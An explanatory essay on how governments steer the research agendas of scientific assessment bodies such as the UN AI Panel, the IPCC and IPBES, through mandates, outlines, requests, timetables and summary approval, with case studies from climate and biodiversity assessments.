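# How political forums set research priorities for international AI scientific assessment bodies

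## What scientific assessment bodies do and how governments can influence their agenda

A scientific assessment body is a group of experts that reviews existing research on a subject and reports on what is known, for governments to use. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Similar bodies cover biodiversity and the ozone layer, and since 2025 the United Nations has had one for artificial intelligence. These bodies are part of the science-policy interface, the institutions and rules through which scientists and governments exchange questions and findings. Political forums, on the government side of that interface, are meetings or bodies where states discuss policy, sometimes with companies and civil society groups. Forums need the scientists' findings and can influence which questions the scientists take up in several ways.

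The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and must produce one summary report a year. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum where the panel presents its report to governments and other stakeholders. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) sets out the rules for both. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva.

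### Reviewing research and steering it

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and publish it in a form that decision makers can use. "Formal" means an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and on whose authority. Publication distinguishes an assessment from the private advice a minister gets from a science adviser. "Selected" matters most for agenda-setting, because nobody can assemble all knowledge and somebody has to choose what to include.

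A scientific assessment team reviews existing research instead of running experiments or collecting data. It reads a large number of results, judges which of them hold up, works out where they agree and states how much confidence they deserve. The IPCC, for example, assesses other people's findings and does not conduct research, run climate models or take measurements itself (IPCC, 2024). The General Assembly gave the UN AI Panel the same kind of job, synthesizing and analysing existing research.

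Assessments can still steer new research. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), in which a US expert committee compared eight environmental assessments, lists identifying new research directions among the things an assessment can do. For example, authors may find few studies on a question, or only poor ones, and say so in print, which gives funders an authoritative list of gaps. Clark and colleagues add that large assessments build networks of scientists and draw their attention toward some issues and away from others. Assessments also take up time that scientists could spend producing new results, as the National Research Council notes. A government that gets its question onto a panel's agenda can therefore influence later studies too, but only indirectly.

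The agenda of a panel that reviews existing research is not neutral even before governments influence it, because it depends on what researchers have already chosen to study. Parkhurst (2016), in *Appeals to evidence for the resolution of wicked problems*, gives the example of sildenafil (Viagra), which by 2001 had been tested in 16 randomised trials and had beaten a placebo in all of them. Strong evidence that the drug works is not a reason to make it a priority of health policy. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes a similar bias in AI, where industry funds much of the research and so draws it towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. Oweke has an interest in the matter, having represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, but the point does not depend on which side one takes. If a panel chose its chapters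 by the volume of published work, it would inherit the priorities of the companies that funded that work.

### The channels of influence

Governments can influence an assessment body's agenda through nine channels. Some operate before the scientific work begins, some during it, and some after the experts have finished drafting.

| Channel | What governments do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Founding mandate | Write the text that creates the body, including any subjects it must leave alone | Before |
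| Choice of members | Nominate, elect or appoint the experts | Before |
| Formal request | Submit a question or topic through an official procedure | Before, or between reports |
| Approval of an outline (scoping) | Agree which subjects the report will cover before authors start writing | Before |
| Informal consultation | Tell the experts what they would like to see, without power to oblige them | Before and during |
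| Funding | Pay, or decline to pay, for the body or for a particular piece of work | Before and during |
| Calendar | Fix the meetings and dates for which reports must be ready | Before, with most effect during |
| Approval of the text | Accept, amend or reject a report or its summary | After drafting |
| Renewal or closure | Extend, change or end the body's mandate | After, with an eye to the next report |

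Governments can shape the agenda most bluntly through the founding mandate, which can exclude or add whole subjects. When the General Assembly confined the UN AI Panel to the non-military domain, it excluded every question about military uses of AI without having to dispute any findings. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended that governments write four working groups into the founding text: one on capabilities and risks, one on impacts, one on access to the technology, and one on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for development. Each subject would then have had its own team of experts and its own regular report, regardless of how urgent the experts considered it. The General Assembly instead let the panel set up working groups as needed.

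Outlines, requests and consultations differ mainly in how hard they are for scientists to refuse. A topic that governments leave out of an approved outline has no chapter and no author, which is why the IPCC's outlines matter so much to its member states. A formal request, of the kind governments send to the biodiversity and ozone bodies, officially raises a question. Consultation does not oblige scientists to act on the views they hear. The General Assembly kept this third channel for itself with the UN AI Panel, whose two Co-Chairs report to its plenary up to twice a year and hear views. The Co-Chairs may find it hard to disregard those views, because the same governments may decide whether the panel continues. That decision could come during the review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in the Assembly session that opens in 2027. Experts who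 want the panel to continue therefore have some reason to cover what those governments care about, even if no government threatens to end it.

The choice of members affects what a panel studies, because experts in different fields ask different questions. A panel of labour economists would not write the same report as a panel of computer security researchers, even under an identical mandate. For the UN AI Panel, the Secretary-General recommends a list of 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them, with attention to geography, gender and a mix of disciplines. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

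Money and time also shape the agenda, but less visibly. The National Research Council found that the most common weakness in past assessments was probably too little funding to fulfil the mandate. Some work then has to be cut, and whoever decides what to leave out influences the agenda. The UN AI Panel relies on existing UN resources and on voluntary contributions, which the General Assembly wants donors to disclose publicly.

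The reporting schedule has a similar effect. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) puts a typical IPCC cycle at five to seven years. The UN AI Panel must have its next report ready for a Dialogue in New York in May 2027, ten months after the previous Dialogue. A question that takes two years of reading to settle does not fit that timetable. But a careful answer is of little use to governments if it arrives after they have decided.

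Government approval of the text comes late and directly affects the conclusions, but it can also influence the agenda. Authors who know that government delegates will review a summary line by line, as they do at the IPCC, have reason to consider beforehand which subjects are worth arguing over.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The usual explanation for why scientific bodies accept government influence on their agenda comes from research on what makes governments and other users act on expert information. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that such information needs three qualities. It is credible if its audience thinks it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the audience thinks the process behind it was fair,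 unbiased and attentive to the interests of everyone concerned. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the follow-up journal article that later writers usually cite, claims that efforts to link science to policy are more likely to work when they raise all three qualities at once.

All three are judgements that particular audiences make, so one government may find a report credible while another distrusts it. Doing well on two does not make up for failing on the third. The standard example is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995. It was intended for the governments that had joined the UN's biodiversity convention, but they had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen and largely ignored the result. Consistent with this, the National Research Council concluded that the assessment had lacked a clear mandate from its audience. The early IPCC had a different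 problem. Participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective, a complaint about legitimacy that better physics would not have resolved.

Steps to improve one quality can damage another. Having officials help frame the questions makes the report more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Scientists who exclude officials protect their own credibility but risk answering questions that nobody in government is asking. Wider participation makes the process fairer, but it can also broaden the subject so much that the report is no longer relevant to any particular audience.

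Cash and colleagues do not think the three qualities always conflict. Bringing scientists from developing countries into an assessment dominated by rich countries can improve all three, because those scientists supply missing knowledge, ask more relevant questions and give more countries a stake in the result. But they admit they have found no formula for balancing the qualities when they do conflict. Their case studies, on water, fisheries, crop research and El Niño forecasts, also involved much less rivalry between great powers than AI does. The framework is therefore a good guide to how an assessment can fail, but less useful for deciding how much say to give any particular government.

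### Choosing the question and choosing the answer

One of those case studies shows a workable division of labour, in which the users had a large say over the questions but none over the science. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers depend on an underground reservoir that years of pumping have depleted. They asked scientists what would happen to the water if, for example, the district capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Government and university scientists then built the models and relied on peer review to check them.

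In the federal US Climate Change Science Program, by contrast, senior officials had to approve each assessment report before its release. This raised the worry that the government could control the conclusions as well as the questions. The programme published each report as it stood before and after government review so that readers could track the changes. A National Research Council committee that examined the assessments thought this helped to some extent, but many scientists remained sceptical. The committee advised involving the intended users in formulating questions throughout and drawing a visible boundary around the scientific findings.

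That advice is sound but incomplete, because the choice of questions can itself bias a decision. Parkhurst separates two kinds of bias in the use of evidence. Technical bias means getting the answer wrong, by running a bad study, picking convenient results or misreading good ones. Issue bias means that the choice of what to study, or of which evidence to consult, tilts a decision towards some concerns and away from others, even when every study is sound. Parkhurst's example is research on American gun laws. Studies of how criminals behave when citizens are armed can support looser laws, while studies of deaths linked to the wide availability of guns typically support tighter control.

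Governments can influence the policy that follows from an assessment by choosing its question, even if nobody alters a finding. Suppose that a panel has room for one chapter on AI tutors in schools. If governments ask how much the tutors raise test scores, the panel would find twenty sound studies, fifteen of which report gains. If they ask instead how pupils manage once the tutor is gone, it would find six sound studies, in five of which the pupils did worse than classmates who had never had a tutor. A minister who read the first chapter would buy the tutors, while one who read the second would hesitate, although both chapters would be accurate and a reviewer who checked them against their sources would approve them.

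Parkhurst accepts that politicians can influence which questions are studied, because choosing which concerns matter is the role of democratic politics. Parkhurst objects to hiding that choice, which makes a decision about values look like a scientific result. By this reasoning, a panel should say who asked for each chapter, and which subjects it left out and why.

### The dispute over a government role

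Supporters of a government role point out that governments can ignore a report. Pouget and colleagues argue that scientific rigour alone does not win political acceptance, and that officials who have taken part in an assessment are more willing to accept its findings. Morse and colleagues proposed a larger government role than the General Assembly adopted, with a council of 40 member states that would approve the experts, advise on the budget and approve the annual report. They argued that indirect political influence makes countries more likely to find the work relevant. Their proposal gave the experts some protection, since the experts' draft would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and a lone dissenter could add only a footnote.

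Opponents of government influence fear that it will distort an assessment's findings. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observed that the IPCC works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. They expected an AI body to face similar pressure, because AI developers stand to gain commercially and geopolitically from presenting their systems as safe. They also thought that the IPCC's reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change. This is weaker evidence of political pressure than it looks, since scientists can also understate it out of caution. The National Research Council warned that the mere perception of government influence can lower an assessment's value to its readers, and that such perceptions are hard to change.

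Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different channels of government influence. The best evidence for involving governments, such as the fate of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, concerns choosing the questions, while the most serious worries concern approving the text. Oweke describes the climate and biodiversity bodies as attempts at roughly letting governments choose the questions and scientists answer them, though in both of them governments also approve the summaries. This division of roles would only partly address the worries, because a government could still avoid a finding it would dislike by keeping the question off the agenda, and such an omission is much harder to spot than a change to the text.

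A panel cannot choose a neutral scope. Pouget and colleagues point out that a report confined to the risks of advanced AI would seem to rank those risks above everything else, which would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. A broader report might lead the United States and the United Kingdom to complain that it diluted the discussion of risk. Pouget and colleagues recommend dividing the work between a broad UN assessment, in which member states would be deeply involved, and a narrower annual report on advanced AI, which independent scientists would control.

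## The IPCC: governments approve the outline and the summary

Governments control an IPCC report most tightly at two points. They agree on its outline before the authors start, and after the authors finish, they approve line by line the summary for policymakers, the short version that most officials read. Scientists make most of the decisions in between. The outline may well be the more important control, although line-by-line approval is better known and authors complain about it more.

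The IPCC uses "the Panel" to mean the plenary of member governments, which does not include the scientists who write the reports.

### From nomination to approval

The IPCC (2018) publishes its procedure as an appendix to its governing principles. Governments adopted the text in 1999 and had amended it seven times by 2013. They divide the work among three Working Groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. Each Working Group has Co-Chairs and a Bureau, a small committee of experts whom governments elect.

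| Step | Who decides | Limits on governments |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the scoping meeting | The Working Group's Bureau, from names that governments, observer organisations and Bureau members put forward | They nominate but do not select |
| Draft outline | The participants in the scoping meeting | Officials take part only if the Bureau picks them |
| Final outline, schedule and budget | The plenary of governments | None |
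| Authors | The Working Group's Bureau | They nominate and give general guidance, but the Bureau may choose people nobody nominated |
| First review | The authors, after experts comment | They receive the draft for information |
| Second review | The authors, after experts and governments comment | They can comment but cannot insist |
| Full report | Government delegates in the Working Group, who accept it as a whole | They do not negotiate the chapters line by line |
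| Summary for policymakers | The same delegates, line by line | The text must agree with the facts in the chapters |

Governments have the most power in the third row. In a single decision, the plenary settles whether to have a report, what it will cover, when it is due and how much money it gets. The report must then follow that plan, so an author who realises halfway through that the outline missed something important can discuss it in an existing chapter but cannot add a new one.

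Governments have much less say in choosing authors. The Bureau has to aim for a range of scientific views and a mix of newcomers and veterans, with at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more. Authors must also follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Governments have some indirect influence because they elect the Bureau, but no government can put its own candidate on a chapter or keep a rival's candidate off.

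In the review rounds, governments have the same standing as other commenters. Each government sends one combined set of comments on the second draft. Two to four Review Editors per chapter help the authors deal with the comments, and these editors cannot be authors or reviewers of the material they oversee. After publication, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses on its website, so anyone can check what a government asked for and whether it got it.

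Governments regain influence at the approval session. The Working Group's Co-Chairs draft the summary, and delegates then go through it sentence by sentence. They seek consensus on each one, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. Approval means that the summary is consistent with the factual material in the full report, and the IPCC asks delegates to consult the authors who lead the chapters to ensure this. Delegates can therefore delete a true statement or make it vaguer, but they should not be able to insert a statement that the chapters contradict.

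After delegates have accepted the full report, its authors may still change the chapters to match the approved summary. Because the summary has to agree with the chapters in the first place, these changes should affect only the wording, not the findings, and the authors must list them in writing. The authors remain responsible for the chapters' content, and the cover of each full report carries a notice that governments accepted it but did not approve it in detail.

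Countries in the UN's climate convention can also use their annual conference to ask the IPCC for a technical paper, which can draw only on material already in IPCC reports. A question that the IPCC has not yet assessed needs a new report, which the plenary has to agree to.

### The special report on 1.5 °C of warming

The Paris climate conference put a question of this kind to the IPCC in December 2015, when it "invited" the panel to produce a special report in 2018 on 1.5 °C of warming, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*. Governments had treated 2 °C as their limit for years and had made it official in 2010. In 2015 a UN dialogue with more than 70 scientists concluded that 2 °C was not a safe limit. The dialogue's report, Carbon Brief recounts, called the science on a 1.5 °C limit "less robust" but still recommended pushing the limit as low as possible. The Paris Agreement followed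 this advice and committed countries to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C.

The IPCC was free to decline the Paris invitation, but refusing would have been awkward because most of the governments in its plenary had just made the request. The plenary considered the invitation in Nairobi in April 2016, together with proposals from governments and observer organisations for special reports on other subjects. It accepted the invitation and chose two more reports, one on land and one on the oceans and ice. It postponed a report on cities to the next assessment cycle, roughly seven years later.

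A scoping meeting in Geneva then drafted an outline, which the plenary approved that October. In approving it, governments broadened the question they had asked in Paris, which was about the impacts of 1.5 °C of warming and the emission pathways that would lead there. The full title of the IPCC's *Global warming of 1.5°C* places both subjects in the context of strengthening the global response to climate change, sustainable development and efforts to eradicate poverty. The last of the report's five chapters deals with development, poverty and inequality. A report on temperatures and emissions alone would have covered much less of what deep emissions cuts might mean for poor countries.

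The IPCC also had little research to review. A scientist writing in The Conversation recalled that researchers knew very little in 2015 about what difference half a degree of warming makes. Many rushed to get papers accepted before the report's cutoff in May 2018, and the scientist thought that so many independent studies had never been done at such short notice. The IPCC released the report on 8 October 2018. In *The IPCC Gets Real about the 1.5°C Target*, Frumhoff (2018), a former IPCC lead author, called it the most sobering IPCC report yet.

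The political request for the report appears to have redirected climate research. Mike Hulme, a geographer who has written widely on the IPCC, argued as early as 2016 that the 1.5 °C goal had changed the context for policy-relevant research and challenged both researchers and the panel. Livingston and Rummukainen (2020), in *Taking science by surprise*, treat the report as a case of climate politics framing the panel's work. They point out that scholars have written much more about the IPCC's effect on policy than about its role as an organiser of research. The rush of studies before the cutoff suggests that the role is real, since the IPCC runs no experiments of its own but prompted many by announcing a subject and a deadline.

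It is harder to know what research this displaced, because nobody can easily list the papers that scientists did not write. Some of those who modelled a 1.5 °C world would otherwise have worked on something else, perhaps the 3 °C world that many thought more likely. A burst of papers before a deadline could also mean that researchers finished planned work sooner, without changing what they studied.

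Defenders of the request can reasonably reply that governments needed to know what they had signed up to and what missing the goal would mean. Some 195 countries had just adopted a goal whose scientific basis their own advisers had described as less robust. *Physics World* listed some of the obvious questions at the time, such as how far mountain glaciers would retreat and which regions would see more drought. The request also met Parkhurst's standard, because the politicians made it publicly and in writing. The answer was also inconvenient for them, because holding warming to 1.5 °C would take rapid and far-reaching changes across major sectors of the economy, and few governments had planned for those changes.

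### What governments removed in 2014

Four years earlier, the trouble had come at the last step of the procedure, when delegates met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve Working Group III's summary on mitigation. They removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by national income and cut a section on international climate agreements to a fraction of its length.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, protested in an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). By his account, delegates would accept the section only if the authors removed everything that made any government uncomfortable, so they cut almost three quarters of the text rather than lose the whole section. He suggested that "Summary *by* Policymakers" would be a better name for the result. He also saw a conflict of interest, since many of the delegates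 were climate negotiators and the text assessed research on their own negotiations.

Two articles published in *Science* that July, both by other contributors to the report, disagreed over the income figures. *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi, 2014) considered the deletions a loss of useful information for readers. *Political implications of data presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014) was more sympathetic to the objectors. Grouping countries by income drew attention to fast-growing emissions in upper-middle-income countries while negotiators were preparing for Paris, where they would argue over whether those countries should take on heavier obligations. Grouping the same data differently would have put more weight on rich countries' past emissions.

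The second pair of accounts is more useful than the first for judging the procedure. Stavins describes governments protecting themselves from research about their own performance, which is hard to defend. The case of the income figures is more ordinary. The numbers were sound, but the authors had chosen one of several ways to present them, and the delegates immediately noticed the political consequences. Deleting the figures was still a poor remedy, because the authors could have shown the data in two groupings side by side.

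None of this changed the full report. The chapter on international cooperation and the analysis of emissions by income group remained, in text that delegates had accepted without editing. But both became less prominent and so lost the great majority of their readers.

### The seventh assessment cycle

Governments have argued about both scope and timetable in the current cycle, which began in 2023. They have had far more success with scope.

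Governments chose the list of reports in Istanbul in January 2024. Delegates argued through Friday night and well into Saturday morning over a decision that might have been fairly straightforward, according to the *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN talks from inside the room. They had already committed to the postponed special report on cities and a methodology report on short-lived pollutants that affect the climate. Carbon Brief reported that they added a methodology report on removing and capturing carbon dioxide and a revision of the IPCC's 1994 guidelines on impacts and adaptation. *IPCC's 7th assessment cycle to deliver product on adaptation* (Bose, 2024), written for the Third World Network, which follows the talks on behalf of developing countries, describes the new guidelines as a significant result. They will include indicators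 for measuring adaptation, and the IPCC will publish them separately from the main report on impacts.

The outlines of the three main reports took another year. Delegates agreed on them in Hangzhou, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). EnviroNews Nigeria noted that governments approved the last outline, for the report on carbon removal, in Lima in October 2025, which settled the scientific content of every planned report.

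In that last outline, delegates left out methods that use the sea to take up carbon dioxide. Countries use methodology reports to count emissions and removals in their national inventories, so whatever a report covers becomes easier to claim credit for. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that favours strong climate targets, welcomed the omission and called the technologies speculative and risky. The panel sent the subject to an expert meeting, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, but the IPCC does not endorse the proceedings of such meetings. Thin evidence is a good reason to leave a method out of accounting rules, but a government that simply disliked the method would have wanted the same outcome, and the outline alone does not show which reason prevailed.

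Governments have had much more trouble agreeing on the timetable. Under the Paris Agreement, they take stock of their collective progress every five years, and the second of these global stocktakes ends at a climate summit in November 2028. During the first, governments invited the IPCC to consider having its reports ready for the second, according to Climate Analytics. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports out by then. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries resisting that deadline.

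The resisting governments say a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and let more countries take part. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), also written for the Third World Network, puts the case more strongly. The Bureaux selected the authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years, and Bomzan presents the choice as between this rush and a reasonable pace that does not "politicise" the science.

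The concern about participation deserves to be taken seriously, and both camps say they share it, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin observed in Lima. A ministry with two climate specialists cannot review three long volumes in quick succession. The charge of politicising is weaker, because deciding to publish after the stocktake is no less political than deciding to publish before it. Governments in Paris also set a year for the 1.5 °C report, and the IPCC met that deadline, though a single five-chapter report is a much smaller job.

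Governments had failed to agree at five meetings in a row when they gathered in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Delegates there went from seven options to four, which Bomzan lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
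| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under the first and last of these options, all three reports would arrive before the summit. But the technical phase of the stocktake, in which experts and officials review the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science report would be ready by then. It is due in spring 2028 and covers the subject governments contest least. The countries pressing for speed are therefore trying to get the other two reports in time for the political negotiations at the end of the stocktake.

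The Addis Ababa meeting ended without a decision on the timetable or the budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting described a "serious funding crisis". Table.Media had reported in March that money was short after the United States withdrew. Delegates met again online in early December and agreed a 2027 budget on the 4th. They postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC announced that work on all the planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the Working Group on physical science, called this optimistic and even misleading, because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

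Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, warned in April that the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed a timetable before the end of 2026. They will miss that deadline. If Skea was right, the governments that wanted later reports have largely got their way without persuading the others, because under a consensus rule every meeting that ends without a decision helps those who prefer delay. Governments agreed the timetables of the previous two cycles with little difficulty. According to IISD, delegates in Lima worried that governments were now micromanaging the Bureau to the detriment of the work.

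### Whether the outline matters more than the wording

Governments' control of the wording can keep a summary from being approved at all, as happened recently at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Its *Global Environment Outlook* assesses the state of the whole environment every five or six years. UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future* dates the adoption of the seventh edition's scoping document to October 2022. Three years later, delegates met to approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, as at the IPCC, and failed. UNEP told the AFP news agency, in a story carried by TerraDaily, that this was the first such failure since the series began in 1997.

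According to a press digest on e-mc2.gr, which draws on *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, the United States had skipped earlier meetings and then opposed the conclusions, along with Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The scientists refused to change their findings. Britain and 28 other countries complained in a statement of attempts at diversion. UNEP still published the full report in December 2025, with an executive summary in place of the one governments were supposed to approve.

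The objecting governments used their strongest veto over the summary's wording, but every chapter remained intact. Similarly, the analysis disputed in Berlin in 2014 stayed in the full report. Sea-based carbon removal, however, has no chapter. Judging by these cases, the outline matters more than the summary, at least for what scientists assess.

Governments can add topics to an outline as well as exclude them. They put poverty into the 1.5 °C report and adaptation indicators into the current cycle, and authors then had to find the evidence. When governments approve the summary's wording, they can mostly delete or soften text, so only their control over the outline can lead researchers to study something new.

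But the claim is weaker if what matters is how governments use a report. A minister who reads only the thirty-page summary will not see a figure that delegates removed from it, even if the figure remains in chapter five. Governments also find it difficult to disown an approved summary in later negotiations, because their own delegates agreed to every line. The seventh *Global Environment Outlook* lacks that standing because it has no approved summary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) recorded that scientific organisations at the UN's environment assembly that December welcomed the report but regretted the missing summary. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, called the outcome regrettable but insisted that the report's integrity was not in question.

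Omissions from an outline are harder to spot than deletions from a summary, so the known cases probably understate how much governments shape outlines.

Governments can hold a report back through its schedule as well as its outline and wording. The IPCC's rules treat scope, schedule and budget as parts of one decision, but in Hangzhou governments agreed the outlines in a week and left the schedule open. They have been bargaining over it since, and when they meet in Singapore they will have gone two years without agreeing when to publish the reports.

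## Formal requests from governments: the biodiversity platform and the ozone panels

A government that wants the IPCC to study a subject has to get it into an outline that the whole plenary accepts. The biodiversity and ozone bodies also take written requests, which leaves a record of who asked for what. The biodiversity platform collects requests through occasional calls, and experts rank them against published criteria before governments choose among them. The countries in the ozone treaty agree on specific questions at a yearly meeting, set a deadline for each, and can have an answer within six months.

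### How IPBES receives and ranks requests

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) dates from 2012 and has 153 member states. Its plenary of governments decides which assessments to carry out and later approves their summaries. The plenary also elects the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees the scientific work, and the Bureau, which oversees administration.

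Governments adopted IPBES's *Procedure for receiving and prioritizing requests put to the Platform* (2013) at their first plenary, in Bonn. Only governments and the governing bodies of international biodiversity treaties may submit "requests". Everyone else, including UN bodies, scientific organisations, Indigenous peoples and companies, may submit "inputs and suggestions", which IPBES promises to take into account "as appropriate". IPBES encourages governments to submit requests jointly or through a treaty's governing body, so that they settle some of their differences before IPBES ranks the requests.

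Each request should come with ten pieces of information. Four concern the need for the work: how it fits the platform's functions, how urgent it is, which policies it would inform, and how large the effects are and who would benefit. Four more concern feasibility: the geographic scope, the complexity of the issues, the available literature and expertise, and the money, staff and time required. Senders must also describe earlier work and explain why IPBES is the right body to fill the gap. If they send several requests, they must rank them by priority.

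Some of these demands are hard to meet together. A sender must show both that earlier work left a gap and that enough research exists to fill it. When hardly anyone has studied a question, the gap is easy to show but the research needed to fill it is scarce.

Submissions must arrive six months before a plenary, and the secretariat posts them online. The Expert Panel and the Bureau then rank them and, twelve weeks before the session, produce a report with the ranked list, an analysis of each request's relevance and an estimate of its effect on the budget. If they need more information to rank a request, they can propose a scoping study. The plenary decides, and governments stated in the first paragraph of the procedure that it does not dictate their decisions.

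### From 43 submissions to three assessments

In July 2018 IPBES called for submissions for its programme up to 2030. It reported the outcome in *Доклад о приоритизации запросов, материалов и предложений в отношении краткосрочных приоритетов* (2019), the Russian edition of its paper on ranking the requests. IPBES received submissions from 13 governments, five treaties and one observer with enhanced rights, as well as 22 from UN bodies and other organisations and two from experts in Indigenous and local knowledge. Thirteen governments is a small number, given that more than 130 attended IPBES's plenary in spring 2019.

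The Expert Panel and the Bureau met in Bonn that October and sorted most of the material into five themes. They judged the themes against the ten criteria, focusing mainly on urgency and policy relevance. They also considered how many requests each theme had received, and gave special weight to requests from treaty bodies because so many governments had sent nothing. IPBES could run at most three assessments at once, and its plenary could approve at most two per session. The Panel and Bureau chose three themes and left the other two for a later call.

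| Theme | Who asked, among others | Experts' advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity and the Sustainable Development Goals | Convention on Biological Diversity, European Union, UNESCO | Assess the links between biodiversity, water, food and health | Governments approved the summary in December 2024 |
| Root causes of biodiversity loss | Convention on Biological Diversity, with Norway and the European Union | Assess the causes and what drives social change | Governments approved the summary in December 2024 |
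| Business and biodiversity | Convention on Biological Diversity, with Japan, Norway and the European Union | Run a two-year "fast-track" assessment of methods | Governments approved the summary in February 2026 |
| Connectivity, or whether species can move between habitats | The conventions on migratory species, world heritage and desertification | Wait for the next call | Governments commissioned it in 2023, combined with spatial planning; due in 2027 |
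| State of biodiversity, including a second global assessment | Convention on Biological Diversity, Japan, Norway, United Kingdom | Wait for the next call | Governments approved its scope in December 2024; due in 2028 |

The plenary took up all three themes that the experts put first. The dates in the last column come from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026).

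The experts had at least as much influence by sorting the requests as by ranking them. The Convention on Biological Diversity, the main UN treaty on the subject, had asked for an assessment that also covered forestry, fisheries, pollution and urbanisation, with the consequences for energy and climate. The experts narrowed the assessment's headline subjects to four. They put a request from Brazil, South Africa and the United States for work on freshwater ecosystems into the fifth theme, along with peatlands, soils and a proposal from vulture specialists for an expert group on scavengers. None of these subjects has since had its own assessment.

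Merging requests can also delay an answer until after the decision it was meant to inform. In the first call, in 2013, Belarus asked for an analysis of methods for valuing ecosystems, to help it revise its national strategies for 2015–2020. IPBES's *Supporting documentation on the prioritization of requests, inputs and suggestions* (2013) records that the experts grouped this request with more general ones and assigned it partly to work on policy tools and partly to a "rapid" assessment of the values of nature. Governments approved the values assessment in July 2022, after the period covered by Belarus's strategies had ended.

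### Whose requests succeed

Backing from the Convention on Biological Diversity seems to have mattered most in 2018. It had requested all three themes that went ahead. Three other treaties backed an assessment of connectivity, and their requests included a joint one from CMS, the migratory species convention, and the UNESCO World Heritage Centre. But the biodiversity convention had not requested it, and the experts postponed the theme. Governments commissioned the connectivity assessment and one other in 2023, and the biodiversity convention's secretariat describes both as responses to a decision by the convention's own conference.

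Five themes in a single call are too few to establish a rule. The convention's members also asked for the second global assessment, which the experts deferred because the first was about to come out. Still, favouring the convention's requests helps IPBES avoid being ignored by its members, who largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995. The drawback is that governments then make much of the choice in the convention's negotiations, before IPBES ranks any requests, and few governments may contribute to those negotiations. When the convention's secretariat invited views in 2024 on what further work IPBES could do, only ten member countries replied.

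A request from a single country is less likely to succeed, even if the country is large. In 2013 China asked for an assessment of the links between conserving nature and reducing poverty, and the experts included the topic in the regional and global assessments. China raised poverty again in 2018, and it was added to the first theme. In 2026 poverty was on a shortlist of four topics and one delegation supported it, but it still has no assessment of its own.

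IPBES's papers also show which kinds of knowledge the process has tended to leave out. In 2018 the experts noted that the first work programme had paid too little attention to institutions and governance, which is partly why they chose the root causes of biodiversity loss as a theme. Indigenous and local knowledge has had little part in the choice of subjects. Two experts in this knowledge had suggested work on intangible cultural heritage, which went into the fifth theme with the freshwater requests. Holders of this knowledge have more say during the writing, when IPBES runs dialogue workshops with them to review the drafts.

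A high rank does not guarantee an assessment either. IPBES ONet's *What should IPBES work on?* (2025), a guide for the organisations that follow the platform, asked for ideas by the end of May 2025 and warned that the experts often merge them. The four highest-ranked topics were pollution, poverty, cities and climate change. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 5 February 2026* (2026), several governments emphasised pollution at the plenary in Manchester, and one delegation called support for the topic overwhelming.

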